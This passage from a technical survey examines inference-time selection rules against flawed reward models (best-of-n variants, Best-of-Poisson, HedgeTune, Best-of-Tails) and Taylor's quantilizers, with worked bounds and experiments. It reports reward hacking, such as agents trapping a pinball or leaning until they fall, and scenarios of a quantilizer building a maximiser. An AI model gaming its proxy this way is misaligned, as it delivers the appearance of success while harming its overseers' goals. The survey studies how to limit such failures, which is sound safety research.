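Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse scores between 0 and 1. They show that the KL divergence from the base distribution is at most

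ln[n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−1/β))].

With β = 0.5 and n = 100, this is 1.94 nats, and it stays below 2 nats for any n. The divergence of best-of-n is about 3.6 nats at n = 100, and it keeps growing with n.

They also bound the rule's *regret*, its shortfall in true value from the best possible answer. For large pools, the bound is

√ε·(√C_U + √C_V) + β·ln C_V.

Here 1/C_U is the probability that the base model writes an answer with the highest proxy score, and 1/C_V is the probability that it writes a truly best answer. ε is a kind of average squared error, which equals the ordinary mean squared error when β is very large and approaches the largest squared error as β shrinks to zero. Best-of-n has the same bound, but with the largest error in place of ε and without the last term. Softening therefore improves the bound when the worst error is much larger than the typical one.

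The bound quickly becomes uninformative. If the base model writes a top-scoring answer 1% of the time and a truly best answer 1% of the time, both square roots of C are 10. An error of √ε = 0.05 then makes the first term 1, which is the whole range of true values. Long answers are far less probable than 1%, which makes the bound even looser. A smaller upper bound for softened best-of-n also does not prove that its regret is lower.

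In their experiment, a small language model, Olmo-2 1B, answered prompts designed to test safety. A language-model judge rated how harmless the chosen answers were, and its rating stood in for true value. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse as n grew to 256, and softening reduced the decline. But the average ratings all stayed within a few hundredths of 0.5, so both the decline and the improvement from softening were small. With a strong reward model, ratings rose to around 0.8, with no comparable decline for softening to prevent.

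### Linear weights

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* introduces inference-time pessimism, which uses the linear weights above a threshold that are optimal under a chi-squared penalty. The method applies these weights by rejection sampling, accepting each candidate with probability proportional to its weight.

The proven guarantee is that, at a fixed penalty, performance does not keep deteriorating as the number of candidates grows. Best-of-n has no such guarantee, and the same analysis proves that it eventually degrades when n is too large. The regret of inference-time pessimism is also as low as any method can guarantee in this setting, up to constant factors. No method can guarantee a regret, measured against a comparison policy, below

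¼·√(C·ε²),

where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's answers. C measures how much more often the comparison policy gives its answers than the base model does. For a policy that picks at random from the truly best 1% of answers, C is 100. If the typical error is 0.05, any method can then fall short of that policy by 0.125 in the worst case.

In tests on school-level maths problems, with several base models and the OASST reward model, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while inference-time pessimism's accuracy kept rising or levelled off. The proxy score under inference-time pessimism stopped rising beyond a certain n, as the theory predicts.

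Even with the guarantee, one must still choose a selection strength, but by setting the penalty, which determines the threshold, instead of n. On the ten-decile curve, a threshold at the 90th percentile yields 0.500, the same as best-of-100.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces *Best-of-Poisson*, a simpler way to approximate exponential weights. It draws a number N from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates N + 1 candidates (μ + 1 on average) and picks the one with the highest score. The chosen answer's quantile is below u with probability u·e^(−μ(1−u)), because the one guaranteed candidate must fall below u and none of the N others may land above it.

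If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats above the lowest possible for the same average score. Replacing scores with their ranks makes them approximately uniform, so the developer can get close to the optimum under a KL penalty without training a model or drawing a large pool. But this guarantee concerns only the proxy score. If the proxy is wrong about the highest-scoring outputs, Best-of-Poisson still shifts probability toward them almost as efficiently as possible.

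*HedgeTune* chooses the setting. It needs a sample of true values, although only once, so it is not a label-free method. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger but more expensive reward model, or a language-model judge, could supply them. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to quantiles and finds the point where the yield stops rising. For best-of-n, this is the n that solves

∫₀¹ Q(u)·(1 + n ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0.

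For the ten-decile curve, the solution is about 4.2, which rounds to 4 and matches the answer in the table of yields. With exponential weights on quantiles, the best β makes quantile and true value uncorrelated among the rule's choices. If they are still positively correlated, a smaller β would raise the yield.

Khalaf and colleagues justify solving for a single point with a theorem that is too strong. It states that the yield has at most one turning point for any bounded true value. Suppose answers are worth 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-3 then yields 0.61, best-of-45 yields 0.05 and best-of-1,000 yields 0.63. Their proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. By the shape-transfer theorem, the yield can have at most as many turning points as Q. On a curve like this one, HedgeTune could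 return the worst n, so a developer should also plot the yield at every n that the labels cover.

The first of their two experiments used 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They set true value equal to the proxy score except among the top-scoring answers, where they made true value fall as the score rose. With the top 5% reversed, softened best-of-n at its best β gave about 10% more true value than best-of-n when n was about 50 or more, which confirms the method on a proxy error that they had built in.

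The second experiment was closer to practice. It followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using proxies of 44 million parameters trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some versions, a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true value rose and then fell as selection grew stronger, and all three rules could be tuned to stop near the peak. In others, selecting by the proxy lowered true value from the start, so the best setting was no selection.

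### Best-of-Tails

*Best-of-Tails*, from Hsu and colleagues, adjusts its caution to each question using only the scores. It first scales them to lie between 0 and 1, then applies the Hill estimator to the gaps below 1, using about the top √n answers. The estimate κ sets an order

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is a constant that the developer chooses. The rule then picks an answer with probability proportional to

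(1 + (α − 1)·U/β)^(1/(α−1)).

As α approaches 1, these weights become exponential. At α = 2 they are linear.

Suppose the five highest scores among 25 answers are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and the sixth is 0.70. The gaps give κ = 0.83, and with κ₀ = 0.1 the order is 1.89, which makes the rule close to linear. If the top five are instead 0.60, 0.57, 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51 and the sixth is 0.50, κ is 0.11 and the order is 1.53, which gives a less cautious rule.

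Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a "heavy tail", meaning that many answers score near the top of a bounded scale. In their model, the share of answers scoring within g of the maximum is g^(1/κ). At κ = 10, 63% of answers score above 0.99, while at κ = 0.1, only one in a thousand scores above 0.5. This differs from a heavy-tailed error, which produces a few scores far above all the others.

The two notions can even lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, and the developer divides its scores by the largest score ever recorded. On a typical question, every answer might then score below 0.05. The estimate would be at most about 0.05, and usually much smaller, so Best-of-Tails would treat the question as light-tailed and move towards exponential weights.

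The theoretical support is an upper bound on regret that combines sampling error, a penalty for moving away from the base distribution, and the gain in proxy score. Approximations to this bound favour linear weights when κ is large and exponential weights when κ is small. They do not show which rule has the higher true value for intermediate κ. Hsu and colleagues describe their formula for α as a heuristic.

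Tests of Best-of-Tails used three small language models and four reward models on school-level maths, multiple-choice questions in maths and chemistry, and competition maths. Each question had 4,096 generated answers, and the methods selected from pools of up to 1,024. A further test on human preferences used a reward model as a stand-in for true value. True value typically rose and then declined with best-of-n and softened best-of-n, and it levelled off early with linear weights. Best-of-Tails reached higher true values than linear weights without the later decline.

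The early levelling-off may partly reflect how they wrote the linear rule, which makes the weight proportional to the score, with no threshold. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule is exactly as strong as best-of-2, however many candidates the developer draws. Best-of-Tails has a similar limit. With the same scores, its strength at order α never exceeds that of best-of-n with n = 1 + 1/(α − 1), so at α = 1.5 it is at most as strong as best-of-3.

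Hsu and colleagues warn that the method's κ₀ and number of top answers need validation, and that the Hill estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 answers. In the tests with checkable answers, they set κ₀ to the median estimate over all questions, so half of the questions get an order above 1.5 however good the reward model is. Gui and colleagues could not compare their limit on n with Best-of-Tails or inference-time pessimism, because the public data lacked the score scaling and answer probabilities that these methods require.

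## Quantilizing when the error cannot be measured

Without labelled outcomes, a chooser cannot estimate the calibration curve or tell whether it falls near the top. The main argument for quantilizing in this case comes from Jessica Taylor's 2016 workshop paper, which proposed the rule. The argument requires only one number, the average amount by which the proxy overstates true value across the base distribution. This number sets a minimum for the average true value that quantilizing yields, and the minimum holds for any error tail and any dependence between error and true value.

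### A bound on hidden cost

Let the *hidden cost* C of an option be the amount by which its proxy score overstates its true value, or zero if there is no overstatement. Then C = max(X, 0), so true value is at least U − C. The chooser treats C as fixed but unknown for each option, and assumes no probability distribution for it.

Let P₀(a) be the base probability of option a and P(a) its probability under a q-quantilizer. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so

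P(a) ≤ P₀(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by C(a), which is never negative, and adding over all options gives

E_P[C] ≤ E₀[C]/q.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work, gives the bound as 10 times the base cost for a 10% quantilizer and 100 times for a 1% quantilizer. If k is the average hidden cost under the base distribution and G(q) is the average proxy score in the top fraction q, then average true value is at least

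G(q) − k/q.

The true value is exactly this low if all the hidden cost falls within the top fraction q and the proxy understates nothing there.

Argmax over all options has no comparable protection. If its choice has base probability p, the hidden loss can be as high as k/p. With k = 0.01 and a one-in-a-million option, the loss could reach 10,000. On a continuous range of options, each option has probability zero, so the loss has no limit. *When to use quantilization* points out that adding a reward for resembling human behaviour does not help if the rule still picks one option.

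Best-of-n makes no option more than n times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the expected hidden cost is at most nk. Best-of-100 and a 1% quantilizer therefore have the same worst-case limit, 100 times k.

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest average proxy score of any rule whose expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's for every cost function. If a rule makes some option more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, it exceeds this cost limit when only that option has a nonzero cost. Every rule that meets the limit therefore makes each option at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, and the quantilizer has the highest average score of all such rules.

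The result assumes that the chooser makes a single decision, knows the proxy scores, and knows nothing about the hidden cost except its average under the base distribution. A chooser who knows where in the ranking the costs lie can do better by avoiding those ranks, as the best-percentile rule does.

### The best q for a given hidden cost

Suppose proxy scores follow a standard Gaussian and the average hidden loss under the base distribution is k = 0.01. As q shrinks, the average score rises slowly, but the worst-case average loss grows in proportion to 1/q.

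| q | Average proxy score | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 2.6% | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is highest when q is about 2.6%. In the worst case, the selected options share a fixed total hidden loss, so selecting more options lowers the average loss per option. Lowering the cut-off score therefore raises the guarantee as long as the added options score above the current guaranteed value. At the best q, the cut-off score equals the guaranteed value, which is 1.94 here.

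If k is ten times larger, at 0.1, the best q rises to 18% and the guarantee drops to 0.90. If k is 0.001, the best q is 0.33% and the guarantee is 2.72. As long as k is positive and the scores have a finite mean, shrinking q towards zero eventually makes the guarantee negative, because the top options' contribution to the overall average score falls to zero while k stays the same.

Taylor's essay *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) starts from a bound on the proxy's average absolute error and adds the option of not acting. The chooser wants the highest value it can guarantee for every true objective consistent with the bound. The solution is a quantilizer for some q, or inaction if no quantilizer guarantees a positive value. In the Gaussian example, if inaction is worth zero, it is the better choice once k exceeds about 0.40.

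### The price of the guarantee

The bound also covers random error, since random errors have an average overstatement too. The next table applies the bound to three earlier examples. In each, the developer knows k but not the error's distribution, and picks the q with the highest guarantee.

| | Gaussian V and error, both with standard deviation 1 | V = ±1, Student-t error | V = ±1, bad answers with twice the error |
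|---|---|---|---|
| Average hidden cost k | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| q with the highest guarantee | 40% | 42% | 52% |
| Guaranteed true value | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Actual true value at that q | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Best quantilizer | Improves without limit as q shrinks | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Best-of-100 | 1.77 | 0.56 | −0.15 |

With independent Gaussian error, the cautious choice gains 61% less than best-of-100. In the other two cases, it beats best-of-100 and comes within about a tenth of the best quantilizer. The guarantee is well below the actual yield in all three cases, because real errors are not concentrated where they would do the most harm.

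Without labels, the developer cannot tell which column applies, and the table does not include their probabilities. Choosing q by the guarantee makes sense when a bad result would be much worse than a missed improvement.

### When another rule has the better guarantee

Carey extended the analysis to proxies that also understate true value. He wrote true value as the proxy score plus a hidden gain or loss, and assumed that the hidden term averages at least −k under the base distribution. Hidden gains on some options can offset hidden losses on others, so this bound on the average is a weaker safeguard.

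| Limit on hidden gains and losses | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Gains have a maximum, losses do not | Quantilizer |
| Losses have a maximum, gains do not | Argmax over all options or a draw from the base distribution, depending on the numbers |
| Neither has a maximum | A draw from the base distribution |

If hidden gains can reach c, the quantilizer's guarantee becomes

G(q) − [k + (1 − q)c]/q.

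With k = 0.01, c = 0.1 and q = 10%, the deduction rises from 0.1 to 1.0, because small gains on the lower 90% of options can offset large losses in the top 10% and keep the average from falling below −0.01.

When losses have a maximum but gains do not, quantilizing is the wrong compromise. In the worst case, every option the quantilizer might pick carries the maximum loss, while huge gains on options it never picks keep the base average up. The quantilizer then loses as much as argmax and has a lower proxy score. Carey's theorem, as printed, is that no rule can guarantee more than either argmax or the base distribution. This is too strong, because the better of the two guarantees more than the worse, but his proof shows that no rule can guarantee more than the better one.

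If neither losses nor gains are capped, any departure from the base distribution can lead to unlimited loss. An adversary can place a large loss on an option that the rule picks more often than the base distribution does, and balance it with a large gain on an option that the rule picks less often.

Measuring overstatement separately avoids this cancellation. The bound with C = max(X, 0) holds even when gains and losses are unlimited, if the average overstatement is finite and known. But that average may be very large. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. If everyday choices have enormous effects through long chains of events, the good and bad effects may cancel out for a human, while a quantilizer keeps much of the harm and loses the benefit.

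For this reason, *When to use quantilization* treats unlimited gains and losses as the realistic case for a fully general autonomous system, and argues for quantilizing only on narrower tasks. For quantilizing to suit such a task, a moderate improvement on human performance must be enough, and the proxy or the human examples must reflect everything important. The system must also not make large unnoticed benefits rarer, and using the proxy must bring enough gain to justify departing from imitation.

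### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated control tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy.

| Task | Recorded human attempts | Proxy | True objective | What an agent trained on the proxy did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | About 3,800 | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
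| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, less a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball |

He played all the Mountain Car attempts himself and recorded the Hopper attempts with a student volunteer over about four hours. The pinball attempts came from a public collection of human play. To build a quantilizer, he ranked the attempts by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate those in the top fraction q. He also trained an ordinary imitator on all the attempts. He reported results for q at 50%, 25%, 10% and 1%, and trained each quantilizer with five random seeds.

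The quantilizers achieved more true reward than the reinforcement-learning agents on all three tasks, but they did not consistently beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the 1% quantilizer did substantially better than the imitator, while quantilizers with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

Video Pinball was the only task in which hidden gains had a maximum, so it was the only one where quantilizers had a theoretical guarantee. But their proxy scores showed no clear upward trend as q shrank. A quantilizer that does not raise the proxy score has no benefit to offset its risk, so the result is better evidence about the training than about the rule. Carey notes that the networks only approximated the selected behaviour and that they learned from a sample instead of the full base distribution. The top 1% contained only about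 9 attempts in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball.

The comparison with reinforcement learning also changes two things at once. The quantilizers imitated people, while the reinforcement-learning agents could find behaviour that no person had shown. Since plain imitation beat those agents too, the quantilizers' advantage may come mostly from staying close to human play. Only the Hopper results give evidence that selecting among the human attempts helped.

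### Setting q from a bound on the proxy's error

The chooser must supply k to use Taylor's bound. In January 2023, Jeremy Gillen proposed setting k from the proxy's measured accuracy, so that a system optimises harder only when its proxy has proved reliable. This requires some labels, but they can be for ordinary options, which are much easier to label than options with extreme scores.

Suppose, for example, that true values and proxy scores both lie between 0 and 1, and that the scores are spread evenly. The guarantee is then 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k), where it equals 1 − √(2k). To set k, the developer labels a random sample of options from the base distribution, finds an average overstatement of 0.01, and adds a margin for sampling error. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray, at 95% confidence.

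| Labelled options | Upper limit on k | Best q | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.049 | 31% | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.014 | 17% | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 14% | 0.86 |

Better evidence about the proxy therefore permits stronger selection, even if the proxy itself stays the same.

In Gillen's own version, the proxy gives each option a probability distribution over its possible true values, so the uncertainty can differ between options. Gillen measures the proxy's accuracy by logarithmic loss, which is large when the proxy gave the true value a low probability. He shifts this loss so that it is never negative, then treats it as the hidden cost in Taylor's argument. If selection makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as before, the average loss can grow by at most the same factor. He then looks for the selection rule with the highest true value in the worst case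 that this limit allows.

The best rule is not always a quantilizer. In Gillen's toy examples, it sometimes excludes the highest-scoring options because the proxy's estimates for them are too uncertain. This rule resembles the correction by expected true value, but it is designed for the worst case the accuracy bound allows and does not assume that the proxy's probabilities are correct.

A sample can bound the average harm only if harm has a known maximum. In the example above, no option could lose more than 1. Suppose instead that a rare disaster causes a loss of 1,000, and that none appears among 1,000 labelled options. At 95% confidence, the data are still consistent with a disaster rate of about 3 in 1,000, and so with an average loss of 3. The bound for a 10% quantilizer would then be 30. As with the calibration curve, changing the base distribution requires new labels.

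*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from a similar assumption, that a reward model is accurate only on answers typical of the base model. It subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers whose reward is uncertain and then applies best-of-n, rather than limiting how far selection can move from the base model's distribution. This can remove a suspicious answer that a quantilizer would keep, but it does not protect against errors that the uncertainty estimate misses.

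### Whether the base distribution is safe

Taylor's bound compares the quantilizer with the base distribution, so it guarantees little if that distribution is dangerous. If a random draw from the base distribution causes a disaster one time in a million, a 1% quantilizer might cause one one time in 10,000. If a random draw causes a disaster one time in 100, the bound allows the 1% quantilizer to cause one every time.

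*Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses where a suitable base distribution would come from. Gillen, like Taylor, favours a model of human behaviour, or at least a set of plans whose results people can evaluate. A uniform distribution over all plans would be a poor choice. If only one plan in a trillion accomplishes the task, q must be around one in a trillion for the quantilizer to succeed reliably, and the bound on hidden cost becomes a trillion times the base cost.

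A human-like distribution also helps answer a common objection to satisficing, that an agent seeking a good enough result might build a maximiser to get it. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. Gillen only partly agrees, warning that a quantilizer might still build or become a maximiser. Under the bound, if a human would build one with probability p, the quantilizer would do so with probability at most p/q. This limit is reassuring only if p is much smaller than q, and p may grow as maximisers become easier to build.

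Quantilizing can also require a lot of computation. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that the computation is large relative to the advantage, which may make quantilizing uncompetitive even if it is safer. Each choice takes 1/q draws, which is practical for short answers at q = 1% but usually not at q = one in a million. Training a model to produce quantilized choices directly would avoid the repeated sampling, but Carey's pinball results show how such a model can fail to reproduce the rule. *Quantilization*, a reference page, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

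### Many decisions in a row

The cap of 1/q applies to one decision. When a system makes m decisions and quantilizes each separately, a particular sequence of decisions can become (1/q)^m times as likely. A language model that quantilized each word of a 100-word answer at q = 50% could make some answers about 10³⁰ times as likely. Quantilizing whole answers at the same q would at most double the probability of any answer.

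Taylor illustrated the difference with two games in which the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. Applying a 12.5% quantilizer to each game separately always gives two numbers above 0.875, which has a probability of 1 in 64 under the base distribution. Applying it to both games together gives a random pair that adds up to at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

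If the hidden costs of separate decisions add up, quantilizing each one is safe in Taylor's sense, because the total cost is at most 1/q times the base total. Her example of costs that don't add up is a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute while another computer records the choices as ones and zeros. After a million minutes, that computer runs the record as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but the whole sequence could spell out a dangerous program that random trading would almost never produce.

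Quantilizing whole plans preserves the guarantee but makes sampling much harder. Gillen suggests building a plan one action at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones, so that the complete plan follows the intended distribution. However, those dependent probabilities are difficult to calculate without examining whole plans. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead extends the method to Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions, by replacing the arbitrary hidden cost with an unknown penalty term of a more specific form.

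### High scores that come only at high cost

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2017 that quantilization can help only if some high-scoring options do little hidden harm. If every high score comes from a harmful exploit, a random choice among the high-scoring options will still be an exploit. Armstrong regards such a case mainly as a sign of a terrible proxy. One real example is the programming task on which some reward models ranked wrong programs above right ones.

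Even with a reasonable proxy, a q that is too large lets in many mediocre options, and one that is too small may leave only costly ones. Suppose the top 0.1% of options have a hidden cost of 10 each and the others have none, which gives the k of 0.01 used in the Gaussian example. A 0.1% quantilizer then incurs the full cost of 10, while a 2.6% quantilizer incurs 0.38 on average. These equal the worst-case costs in the table, so the guarantee already covers this kind of failure, but only if k includes the costly options. A developer who estimates k from a small sample of ordinary choices could easily miss them.

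Armstrong considered a rule that picks at random among options scoring within some percentage of the maximum. This excludes mediocre options more reliably but is also more likely to leave only harmful ones. He suggested changing the task so that good, harmless solutions are common. For example, a system could receive credit for making one paperclip and none for making more, with wire-making tools nearby. Many ordinary plans would then score at or near the maximum, so the quantilizer could succeed without a tiny q. The designers must still judge correctly that such plans exist and are safe.

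### Comparison with an optimiser that has a short output

Another objection is that a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimiser whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits, which is 6.6 bits for q = 1% and 20 for q = one in a million. In a numbered list of random draws from the base distribution, the first draw in the top fraction q will usually appear within a few multiples of 1/q places. An optimiser can therefore match the quantilizer by naming that draw's position, which takes log₂(1/q) bits plus a small constant.

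The reverse holds if the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions. The best plan that n bits can describe then has a base probability of at least 2^(−n), up to a constant factor. A quantilizer whose q is below that probability must choose a plan that scores at least as well. One critic concluded that quantilization is a failure because it amounts to restricting an AI's output and MIRI had already found that approach unsatisfactory.

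The comparison concerns proxy performance, whereas safety depends on what the optimiser uses its bits to specify. An optimiser that uses them to pick one of 100 fresh draws from human behaviour is applying best-of-100, so its expected hidden cost is at most 100 times the base cost, the same as for a 1% quantilizer. An optimiser that can use its bits to write a short computer program has no such limit, because a human might almost never write that program. The reverse argument fails for a human base distribution because a plan can be easy to describe yet extremely unlikely as human behaviour.

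A 25% quantilizer of human actions is therefore comparable to an imitator of humans in which an optimiser chooses two of the random bits. With two bits, the optimiser can search only about four human-like plans, so it has little chance of finding a harmful one. With 20 bits, it can search about a million, and the bound on hidden cost is about a million times the base cost, whether the system is described as a quantilizer or as an imitator.
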